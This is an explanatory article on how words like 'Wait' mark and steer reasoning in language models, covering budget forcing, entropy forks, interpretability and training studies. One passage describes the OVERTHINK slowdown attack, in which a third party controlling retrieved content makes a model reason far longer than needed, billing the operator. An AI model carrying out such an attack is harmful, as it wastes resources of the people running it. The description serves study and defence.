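# Single discourse tokens such as "Wait" as controls on reasoning models, and as targets for attack

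## How a reasoning model generates text, and where a token can be changed

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it answers. Given a hard competition problem, it may fill several pages with trial calculations, checks and corrections before giving a numerical answer. Developers train models this way because writing out the working first tends to improve answers to difficult questions in mathematics, programming and science. This working is called the reasoning trace, and many commercial services hide it from the user.

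Words such as "Wait", "But", "So" and "Alternatively" appear frequently in reasoning traces. They often occur where the reasoning turns, restarts or continues, which makes them candidates for use as controls. Without retraining the model, an operator can add one of these words to extend the reasoning or block one to shorten it. An adversary might want to make the model reason for far longer than a task needs, to run up someone's bill. How much either can achieve depends on how the model generates text and which parts of that process each can access.

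### One token at a time

A language model takes text and produces the next token, which is often a word or part of one. The new token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃, … are the tokens that follow, each token depends on x and on every y before it. If an operator inserts a word, the model processes it exactly as it would a word it had generated.

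At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here z is the logit and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it rises. The software then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, divided by T. Editing logits therefore gives precise control over these ratios. At T = 1, subtracting 5 from one token's logit divides its probability relative to any other token by about 150 and leaves the ratios among the other tokens unchanged.

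Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single change can redirect everything after it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story that depends on whether Billy wakes up in a hotel or a spaceship. In another example, a model asked who the British head of state is answers Queen Elizabeth if its reasoning puts the current year at 2021, and King Charles if it puts the year at 2024.

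To test the idea, the team took answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token, they swapped in other probable tokens, had the model finish the text many times, and compared the final answers. On one trivia question, the correct name was the most likely answer until the 34th token, after which a wrong name became almost certain. The team had expected most swaps to change only the wording. Some of the tokens that changed the outcome were surprising, including punctuation marks.

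*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied a reasoning model, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, as it worked on competition mathematics. Over more than a million tokens, it computed the entropy at each position, −Σ p log p, which is close to zero when one candidate token has nearly all the probability. About half the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the preceding text almost determined them. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while word endings and fragments of formulas had very low average entropy. Lowering the temperature only at the high-entropy positions hurt accuracy clearly more than lowering it only at the rest, which fits the paper's description of the high-entropy positions as forks.

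High entropy alone is weak evidence of a fork, though, because entropy can also be high where the candidates are nearly equivalent, such as "company" and "company's" (*Reasoning Pattern Matters*, 2025). A more reliable test is to change the word, regenerate the rest and see whether the outcome changes.

### The reasoning trace and the marker that ends it

A reasoning model generates a reasoning trace, then an answer. In the notation of *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), each reasoning token depends on the prompt and the reasoning so far, and each answer token depends on the prompt, the whole trace and the answer so far. Editing the trace can therefore change the answer even when the user's question stays the same.

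A special token, the end-of-thinking marker, closes the reasoning trace and starts the answer. It has a logit like any other token, so whoever controls generation can make it more likely, less likely or impossible, or can insert it directly. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces budget forcing, a method that inserts the marker to end the reasoning, or blocks it and adds "Wait" to prolong the reasoning.

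Discourse tokens are words such as "wait", "so", "therefore" and "alternatively" that mark a step or turn in the reasoning. The term comes from *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026), which studies the first token after each paragraph break, on the view that breaks separate steps and that words there are less likely to belong to the problem's subject matter. The early-stopping method in *LYNX* (2025) checks whether to end the reasoning only at "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively", while Song and colleagues check at the end of every sentence. A "step" in one experiment may therefore be several steps in another.

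A simplified example shows how strongly the end-of-thinking marker affects the length of a trace. Suppose that a trace consists of segments, and that the model produces the marker with a fixed probability p at the end of each one. Let L be the average number of segments. The model always writes the first segment. It then continues with probability 1 − p, and if it does, the expected number of further segments is again L. So L = 1 + (1 − p)L, which gives L = 1/p. The model writes 5 segments on average at p = 0.2 and 50 at p = 0.02. At temperature 1, lowering the marker's logit by about 2.5 is enough to raise the average from 5 to 50.

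If an operator blocks the model's first n attempts to stop, each blocked attempt adds another 1/p segments on average, so the average total becomes (n + 1)/p. Blocking two attempts turns an average of 5 segments into 15, or 50 into 150.

In a real model, p changes with the content. ThinkBrake relies on this. At each sentence boundary, it compares the marker with the most probable alternative and stops the reasoning once the gap is small, on the assumption that the gap narrows as useful work runs out. Adding "Wait" also changes the text, and therefore p at every later boundary, in a way the formula cannot predict. The illustration also covers only the length of the reasoning, which does not determine whether the answer is right.

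### Longer reasoning and accuracy

Test-time scaling is the rise in accuracy when a model gets more computation while answering. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define the scaling curve more neutrally, as the average score a method reaches at each computation budget, and note that the curve need not rise. They also distinguish three ways of using the budget. A system can lengthen a single trace, generate many complete answers and choose among them (by majority vote, for instance), or search through unfinished traces and drop the poor ones. Adding or banning "Wait" is a way to lengthen or shorten a single trace. This is simple to run, but because there is only one trace, the model has to correct an early mistake later in that same trace.

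Three tests recur in the experiments. The descriptions follow Muennighoff and colleagues:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The 2024 set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.
- MATH500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems of varying difficulty.
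- GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%.

AIME has few problems, so a gain or loss of a few points can be due to chance. Song and colleagues therefore averaged their main AIME results over 32 runs.

Overthinking is reasoning that continues well past what the task needs. It wastes tokens and sometimes leads the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. To estimate how often this happens, Song and colleagues took traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, inserted the end-of-thinking marker at every sentence boundary, and let the model answer from each point. They then picked the best stopping point in hindsight. Average accuracy on mathematics and tool-use tasks rose by 8%, with 72% fewer reasoning tokens. In 61% of the failures on AIME problems, stopping earlier would have produced a correct answer.

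These figures are upper limits, because picking the best stopping point requires knowing the right answer, and a long trace gives many chances to land on it by luck. Much of the waste is real, but finding the right place to stop is much harder than showing that one existed. Without knowing the answers, ThinkBrake saved 26.5% of the tokens on the same model across six mathematics and science tests, but average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.7%.

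### Reinforcement learning and distillation

A model can come by its "Waits" in two quite different ways, and several later results turn on the difference.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a fairly pure case, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a base model, sampled 16 attempts at each question and scored them with automatic checks. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was enclosed in tags, but not on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning traces grew much longer.

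A set of ten reflective words, including "wait", "but" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But at around step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the attempts' length and accuracy both jumped. Some of the late rise in "wait" may therefore be due to the higher limit.

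A distilled model learns by imitation. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples prepared with the larger model, training them to reproduce its reasoning token by token. Such a model learns to write "Wait" where its teacher did, whether or not the word helped there. Under reinforcement learning, a habit is more likely to survive if attempts that contain it tend to succeed. This gives some reason to expect "Wait" to be more useful in a model trained with reinforcement learning, though it does not prove it.

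Imitation can produce higher scores than reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), in a case study retelling the DeepSeek work, gives an AIME 2024 score of 72.6% for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model and 47.0% for a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 examples, which raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0% before any budget forcing.

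A model can also belong to both categories. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, first imitated thousands of examples in a conversational style and then went through alternating stages of both kinds of training. The whole training recipe seems to matter for discourse tokens. Hwang and colleagues compared three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base and found that the words associated with right and wrong answers differed with the training. The words stayed nearly the same across distilled DeepSeek models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which share a recipe. A finding about "Wait" in one model family may therefore not hold in another of the same size.

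### Who can reach what

Someone can intervene in the prompt, the retrieved material, the reasoning trace, the logits or the weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets). In the table, a third party is anyone whose web page, document or code the application reads. The host runs the model on its computers, and the publisher trains and releases it. The entries describe the direct access each party usually has.

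| Place | User | Third party | Application developer | Model host | Model publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Yes | No | Yes, can add to it or rewrite it | Yes | No |
| Retrieved material | Sometimes, by supplying files | Yes, for its own pages and files | Yes, selects and filters it | Yes | No |
| Reasoning trace | No | No | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Logits | No | No | Rarely | Yes | No |
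| Weights | No | No | No | Yes, if it holds a copy it may alter | Yes |

One party can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, publishes and hosts its own models. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) becomes its host and gains access to every row. If they alter the weights and release the result, they also become a publisher.

Third parties have the narrowest direct access, but what they write can still enter the text on which every reasoning token depends. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) build slowdown attacks, which make a model generate far more reasoning tokens than a task needs. The attacker only needs to control a source that the application retrieves. They also note that many applications are free or charge a flat fee, so the application's operator pays for the extra reasoning and the user may notice only a delay.

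Commercial hosts mostly hide the reasoning trace. OpenAI hides reasoning tokens but bills them as output. Developers can set the reasoning effort and cap total output, but a response that hits the cap may end before any visible text appears. Anthropic omits the thinking text by default on Claude 5 and later models, though developers can ask for a summary. Anthropic and the caller exchange the thinking in encrypted blocks, and for some accounts Anthropic rejects requests in which the caller has changed the text before an earlier block. According to AWS's *Extended thinking* documentation, callers who use Claude's thinking through Amazon's cloud cannot write the opening of the response or change the temperature.

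DeepSeek gives outside developers more access to the trace. A trial feature in its *Chat Completions API* lets callers supply text as input for the chain of thought. DeepSeek also shows callers the full trace of its deepseek-reasoner model, but does not support temperature and similar sampling settings for that model. Experiments that insert a word halfway through a trace, or change the word's logit, generally require the access a host has, which researchers get most easily by running open-weight models themselves.

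## What words like "Wait" mark in a reasoning trace

When a reasoning model writes "Wait" and then corrects a mistake, the word may have caused the correction, or the network may already have been on course to correct itself, with "Wait" being how such passages usually open. If the word causes the correction, an operator should be able to trigger a recheck by inserting it and prevent one by banning it. Either change may have little effect if the network was already going to correct itself before the word appeared.

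### "Wait" in right and wrong answers

Hwang and colleagues measured how likely models were to open a paragraph with a given word. At every paragraph break in a trace, they recorded the probability that the model gave the word as the next token, and averaged these values over the trace. They then averaged over all the traces that reached a correct answer and, separately, over all those that did not. For R1-32B, the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, the gaps were large:

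| First word after the break | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| But | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Wait | 15.4% | 25.8% |

These associations vary more with the training recipe than with model size. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, probably started from the same base model as R1-32B, yet "The" is associated with wrong answers in QwQ-32B and right ones in R1-32B. The word with the widest gap in QwQ-32B is "Alternatively" (7.8% against 17.8%).

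These findings don't show that "Wait" causes errors. Harder problems produce more false starts and more wrong answers, so "Wait" would appear more often alongside wrong answers even if every use of it helped. Hwang and colleagues suggest that models use the word when trying to rescue a failing line of reasoning. They claim only a correlation, and say that testing the word's function would require intervening on individual "waits".

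The same association appears in a far smaller model. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, studied 6,023 responses from a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. They counted "thinking tokens" such as "wait", "hmm", "however" and "but", and found twice as many in wrong responses as in right ones. The average response had 106, and 37% of them were "wait". In the 100 responses with the most "waits", the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it wrote it.

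The 0.88 figure doesn't support Ding and colleagues' claim of overconfidence, because it covers only places where the model wrote "wait", and a sampled word usually has a high probability. The counts are also hard to reconcile. At 37% of 106, an average response would have about 39 "waits", yet the 100 responses with the most "waits" had 492 in total, or about five each. The 0.88 may therefore come from a small part of the data.

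### Errors make the word more likely

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Because both versions address the same problem, this comparison can separate the effect of the error from the difficulty of the problem.

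The main test compared OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the versions with an error and 19.9% of those without one. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. So an error in the text makes "wait" more likely, at least when the error is arithmetical, and reinforcement learning strengthened the effect in this model.

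"Wait" is still a weak sign of an error. If 100 of 1,000 steps contained errors, about 74 "waits" would follow the faulty steps and about 229 would follow the sound ones, so only about a quarter would follow a mistake. The trained model also used the word where nothing was in doubt. On one problem solved both before and after training, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times and the final version wrote it 36 times, including in the sentence "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

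Kou and colleagues also found that models nearly always get "wait" from their training data. They examined 18 runs in which developers applied reinforcement learning to base models that did not use the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. OLMo-3 acquired it during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining whose data included reasoning traces, and its rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens.

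Reinforcement learning can then make the word more or less common, depending on the recipe. It more than doubled the rate in OLMo-3. In another experiment, the team first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 traces to teach it to write "Wait", which brought the rate to 7.52 per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

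These results suggest that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model may already have used "wait" before reinforcement learning made the word more common. They also show that a model can improve greatly at mathematics without ever writing it. Counting "waits" cannot show whether such a model rechecks its work in other words or silently.

### How often reconsidering changes the answer

If "Wait" marks real reconsideration, the model's answer should sometimes change after it. Hwang and colleagues followed the answer through the trace. They cut traces short at successive points, prompted the model for its answer, and computed the probability it gave to the correct one. For an answer with several digits, this is the product of the probabilities of the digits, each given the ones before it:

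P(answer) = P(d₁) × P(d₂ | d₁) × P(d₃ | d₁, d₂) × …

In traces that ended correctly, this probability tended to leap at one point instead of climbing steadily. The team called this the probability jump and located it at the point where the average rose most from the four measurements before to the four after.

A "wait" before the jump counts as a "rethink" and typically opens a passage such as "Wait, but actually ...". One after the jump counts as a "recall". By then the model has in effect reached its answer and is checking or restating it.

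The team then compared R1-32B, which was trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, a model from the group that introduced budget forcing, which was trained on about 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many "waits". But a rethink "wait" in R1-32B was about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of over 80 percentage points in the answer's probability. A thousand examples seem to be too few to teach a model where "wait" helps, even though the model learns to write it often.

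However, the labels depend only on position, so a "wait" anywhere before the jump counts as a rethink, even if it is unrelated to the jump. Locating the jump also requires knowing the correct answer, so the method is useful for studying finished traces but not for deciding, during generation, whether a particular "wait" is worth following.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted how often the answer changed within a trace. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. A separate language model marked every place where a trace reached a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of 426 sampled marks. The team treated the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection, and checked whether the two candidates were the same and whether they were correct.

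More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure is a share of reflections, not of problems. If a model corrects itself once and then checks the new answer nine times, only one reflection in ten is a correction, even though that correction determined the result. The count also excludes everything before the first candidate answer, where many rethink "waits" occur. The figure is good evidence that late rechecking seldom helps, but it provides little evidence about a "Wait" in the middle of a derivation.

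Late reflections that hardly change a model's answer can still be good material for training another model. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning traces off after the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, then fine-tuned two ordinary models on each set, using the same number of training tokens every time. Models trained on the longest versions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3. The researchers suspect that traces with more reflection contain more varied routes to the same solution.

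### What the network has computed before the word appears

Each layer of a language model produces an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. The last layer's state determines the logits of the next token. The state that gives "Wait" a high probability therefore exists before "Wait" appears in the text, and researchers can examine it for signs that the reasoning is about to change direction.

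Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, estimated the mutual information between a model's state at each reasoning step and its state when it reads the correct answer. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Most steps scored low, with a few sharp peaks. The team counted a step as a peak if its score exceeded the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. In six reasoning models, between 0.5% and 4.8% of steps were peaks.

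When the researchers converted the peak states into the tokens those states made most likely, they often got "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". They also found that suppressing these words lowered accuracy, though Ding and colleagues saw little loss when they penalised a similar list.

The case for the importance of these peaks rests partly on a mathematical bound. With H(y) as the uncertainty about the answer y before any reasoning, and hⱼ as the state at step j, the probability of a wrong answer satisfies

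P(error) ≤ ½ [H(y) − Σⱼ I(y; hⱼ | h₁, …, hⱼ₋₁)]

Each term in the sum is the information that a state adds beyond all earlier states. The peaks instead measure how strongly a single state is related to the answer, and a state can score highly by repeating what earlier states already contained. Qian and colleagues have good evidence that states leading to "Wait" often contain a lot of information about the answer, but the bound does not show that those states produce that information.

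A turn in the reasoning can be visible partway through the computation of a single "Wait". *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) decoded the middle layers of DeepSeek-R1-style models as though each were the final layer. Words that signal a turning point were already prominent there, but "Wait" became dominant only in later layers.

All of this is observation. To find out whether the earlier state influences what follows, researchers have to change it, and Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, did so in the distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama, with 8 billion parameters. They proceeded in three steps:

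1. They trained a crosscoder, a tool that breaks internal states down into a large set of simpler components, called features. It covered the reasoning model and its base model together and had 32,768 features.
2. They took traces that stopped just before a "wait" and estimated how much the word's probability would change if they set each feature to zero. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.
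3. They added each of these features to the model's state in varying strengths while the model was writing, or subtracted it, and read the continuations.

The test prompt asked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Amplifying features that favour "wait" often produced strings of repeated "wait", and subtracting them made the word disappear. Features that lower the word's probability had more varied effects. When some of them were amplified, the model went back to its initial approach, brought up irrelevant knowledge or repeated that it did not know. For several features, steering in one direction made the model wrap up and answer, while steering in the opposite direction made it continue reasoning.

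In a further test on 100 MATH500 problems, the team amplified four features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens. The unmodified model solved 81 problems. With each of the three features that lower the probability of "wait", the model solved 84, 81 and 79, which is within the range of chance, but its responses became 21% to 39% longer. Amplifying the fourth feature, which raises the probability of "wait", cut the score to 61 and lengthened the responses by 45%.

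The length of the reasoning and the probability of "wait" can thus move in opposite directions, so the word cannot be the only thing that keeps the reasoning going. The evidence comes from only one model, and the descriptions of behaviour come from only one prompt. Strong changes to a network's state also damage the text it produces, which may explain some of the odd continuations.

A second intervention study used Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes pushing the model off topic by adding an irrelevant feature to its internal state at every token. When asked how to calculate probabilities, for example, the model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the question. Such restarts occurred in 7.4%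 of the responses with the interference, and about half of them led to a better answer. None occurred in 7,892 responses without it.

The team identified 26 features that distinguish responses matching their question from responses to some other question. In 146 episodes of self-correction, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in responses without self-correction. Their activity was high before the correcting phrase and declined after it. When the researchers set all 26 to zero, the rate of restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce the rate.

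Off-topic text alone can set off a correction, so "Wait" need not mean that the network has detected a problem in its own state. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into a fresh run of the model without any interference. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching runs with interference, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half. The 26 features may largely reflect a mismatch between the question and the text already written, which would still place the relevant computation before the word "Wait".

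In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. They could use a simple classifier to read the decision from the model's internal state before the response began, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Altering the state along the direction that encodes the decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the reversed choice. Deciding whether to call a tool is simpler than finding an error in a proof, so the result may not apply to every "Wait".

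### What a single word can still change

Even when the model's state before "Wait" already favours a change of course, it sets only the probability that the model will write the word. At 0.88, the model will write "wait" nearly nine times in ten, so the choice is almost settled beforehand. At 0.4, random sampling determines whether the word appears, and the word itself matters more.

An operator who inserts "Wait" may be supplying it where the model's state favoured a different word. Ding and colleagues inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, and the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. It is harder to establish whether the inserted word also makes the model reconsider.

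To find out, Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps and compared its effect with that of a neutral "Next,". As judged by a language model, the fully trained OLMo-3 revised the step in 20.8% of cases after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,", while the base model did so in 11.7% and 5.0%. By the same measure, the effect was large even in a Qwen base model that never writes "wait" on its own, which would suggest that models respond to the word's ordinary meaning.

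But the judge was unreliable. On 40 continuations that human experts also labelled, it caught only about a quarter of the revisions the experts found. An automatic check for changed values showed no difference between the two words, but it was even less reliable. Only 5 of the 50 changes it flagged were real. The researchers treat the experiment as inconclusive.

An inserted "Wait" gives the model no information about the problem. The word is the same whether the previous step was right or wrong, so the model must still find any mistake itself. McKenzie and colleagues saw this limit when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on artificial examples of self-correction. The model learned to restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. They tried only one training recipe, and another might do better. Still, budget forcing's gains from an added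 "Wait" presumably come from problems where the model could already find the mistake but would otherwise have stopped too soon.

Banning "Wait" also has a limited effect, because the state that favoured the word remains and can lead to a similar passage with a different opening. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) shows that a network can abandon an answer with no discourse token to prompt it, though the model it examined is built differently from the ones that write "Wait". That model has 3.5 billion parameters and reasons by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, without writing anything in between. Cui and Ye read off its preferred answer to multiple-choice questions after each of 30 passes. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one option for at least three passes and then switched to another, and 52% of the switches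 ended on the correct answer.

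## Budget forcing: ending or prolonging the reasoning by force

Muennighoff and colleagues developed budget forcing while looking for the simplest way to make accuracy rise with computation. Much of the later work on added "Waits" and forced answers starts from their procedure.

### The procedure in both directions

To put an upper limit on the reasoning, the software takes these steps:

1. It counts the tokens in the trace as the model writes them.
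2. If the model produces the end-of-thinking marker before the limit, the software does nothing.
3. If the trace reaches the limit, the software appends the marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:".
4. The model writes the best answer it can from the reasoning it has.

To prolong the reasoning, it does the opposite:

1. It lets the model reason until the marker is about to be the next token.
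2. It blocks the marker and, optionally, appends "Wait" to the trace.
3. The model continues from the lengthened text.
4. The software repeats this a set number of times, then lets the marker through.

In the team's example, the model is asked how many r's are in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter but lists only eight letters, because it counts the double r as one. It concludes that there are two r's and starts to end its reasoning. The software blocks the end marker and appends "Wait". The model then rereads the question, spells out the word again, counts three r's and answers 3.

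The team made s1-32B, the model in these experiments, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary Alibaba model, on 1,000 reasoning traces. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write a trace for each. They dropped most questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose the 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Of the chosen traces, 53.6% reached a correct answer, which the team accepted because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

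### Control, scaling and performance

To compare budget forcing with other ways of setting the length, Muennighoff and colleagues defined three measures. Let A be a set of test runs, let a be the average number of thinking tokens in a run, and let f(a) be that run's accuracy. Then:

Control = (number of runs with a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max) / |A|

Scaling = average of [f(b) − f(a)] / (b − a) over all pairs of runs with a < b

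Performance = the highest f(a) in A

Control is the share of runs that stay within the requested limits, scaling is the average slope of the accuracy curve, and performance is its highest point. On AIME 2024 the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
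| Step limit stated in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Prompt asking for short or long thinking | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
| Resampling until the trace is short enough | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

The prompts failed to control the length of the reasoning. A version of the model trained on prompts with token limits used 7,939 tokens on average when told to use at most 1,024. Another version counted down its remaining steps, but it wrote longer steps when given fewer, and sometimes continued past zero to "-1 steps left". Asking for only a little thinking produced longer traces than making no such request (8,033 tokens against 6,109).

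The measures favour budget forcing to some extent. A hard cap has perfect control by construction, and performance is taken from the best of several runs, so a lucky run can raise the score. The scaling figures are hard to reproduce. The token counts and accuracies in the paper's appendix give a slope of 4.1 points per thousand tokens for the short and long prompts, and 6.7 for stated token limits combined with a forced ending. The paper's own values are 25 and 13, which reverses the order. All four slopes are positive, however, and the practical conclusion holds: a program that counts tokens enforces a limit far better than a model that has to count its own.

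### Two problems out of thirty

Blocking the marker up to four times raised s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%. The gains leveled off at six, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The model's context window also limits how long the reasoning can continue.

The contest has only 30 problems, so that is a rise from 15 correct answers to 17. AIME 2025, which has another 30 problems, adds a little support, as the score rose from 26.7% to 36.7% with four added "Waits", or from 8 correct answers to 11. But the team's later model, s1.1, showed no gain on either contest. Its scores stayed at 56.7% and 50.0% with one or two added "Waits", although its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 60.6% to 63.6%, or by six questions. Replications are needed to test whether the gain carries over to other models and tasks.

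The team also tried different strings, blocking the marker twice each time:

| Text appended | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" beats "Hmm" by one AIME problem and ties with it on the other two tests, which is very weak evidence that "Wait" has a special property. In another comparison with the same one-problem gap, between training on 1,000 examples and on all 59,000, the team's 95% interval for the difference ran from −13.3 to +20.0 points. Scores also varied when the team repeated a run with the same settings and no random sampling, because tiny numerical differences in the hardware's calculations could change one token after thousands of identical ones, and the rest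 of the trace then diverged.

The comparison gives somewhat stronger evidence that appending a word is better than appending nothing. With the marker blocked and no string added, the model answered 14 fewer problems correctly on MATH500 and five fewer on GPQA Diamond. A plausible reason is that the text before the marker reads like a finished argument, so when the software only blocks the marker, the model has to continue from a point where almost any other next word is unlikely. Appending "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively" gives it an ordinary way to go on.

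### Why the longer samples were more often wrong

Resampling has the worst slope in the comparison. For each problem, the team sampled traces at temperature 1 until one came in under a length limit. This took an average of 655 attempts per problem at a limit of 3,500 tokens, but only one at 16,000. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, so the longer traces were more often wrong.

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect this is because short traces tend to be those that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and attempts to recover from them. One geometry problem from the contest asks for a special point on a line segment, which a solver can find from the curve that a whole family of segments touches. In a trace of 3,981 tokens, the model correctly identified the curve as an astroid and solved the problem. In a trace of 5,923 tokens, it took the curve to be a circle,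 ran into contradictions, tried several other approaches and ended with a wrong answer.

Suppose half of a model's traces on some problem start well, take 3,000 tokens and are right 80% of the time. The other half start badly, take 8,000 tokens and are right 40% of the time. Average accuracy is 60%. Keeping only traces under 4,000 tokens raises it to 80%, because this discards every bad start. Cutting all traces off at 4,000 tokens does not have that effect, because it keeps the bad starts and gives them less room to recover.

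Length by itself is therefore a poor sign of quality. A trace can be long because the problem is hard, because the model made an early mistake, or because it kept checking an answer that was already right. Extra tokens help in only some of these cases. The resampling result shows which traces tend to be short, but not what would happen if the software shortened or lengthened a particular trace.

### How much of the scaling curve comes from truncation

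The curve for s1-32B combines runs that the software cut short with runs that it prolonged. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, separated the method into three parts: fine-tuning on long traces, capping the length, and adding "Wait". If fine-tuning on long traces produces the rising curve, models without that training should not show it.

Wu tested the cap on AIME 2024 with four models. Two of them, s1 and DeepSeek-V3, had been trained on the traces of reasoning models, and the other two, ordinary Qwen models, had not. Whenever an output passed the cap, the model had to answer at once. Wu started each model at a cap it rarely exceeded, then roughly halved the cap at each step. All four models were more accurate with higher caps. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the base model for s1, also showed this pattern, although its accuracy was low even at the highest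 cap.

The reason is simple. Let nᵢ be the number of tokens a model needs to reach a correct answer on problem i, with nᵢ infinite if it never gets there. Leaving lucky guesses aside, accuracy at a cap of B tokens is

f(B) = (number of problems with nᵢ ≤ B) / (number of problems)

Accuracy under a length cap B can only rise with B, and it levels off at the model's uncapped accuracy. Any model whose problems need different amounts of text will produce such a curve, which only shows how accuracy falls when a model of fixed ability has less room to reason. Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces and accuracy grew together during reinforcement learning as the model surpassed its earlier ability.

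The ordinary Qwen models began to lose correct answers when their output was capped about 100 tokens below the length they needed, but s1 could still answer some problems correctly when its output was cut to a third. This fits the finding that much of a reasoning trace comes after the model has reached its answer.

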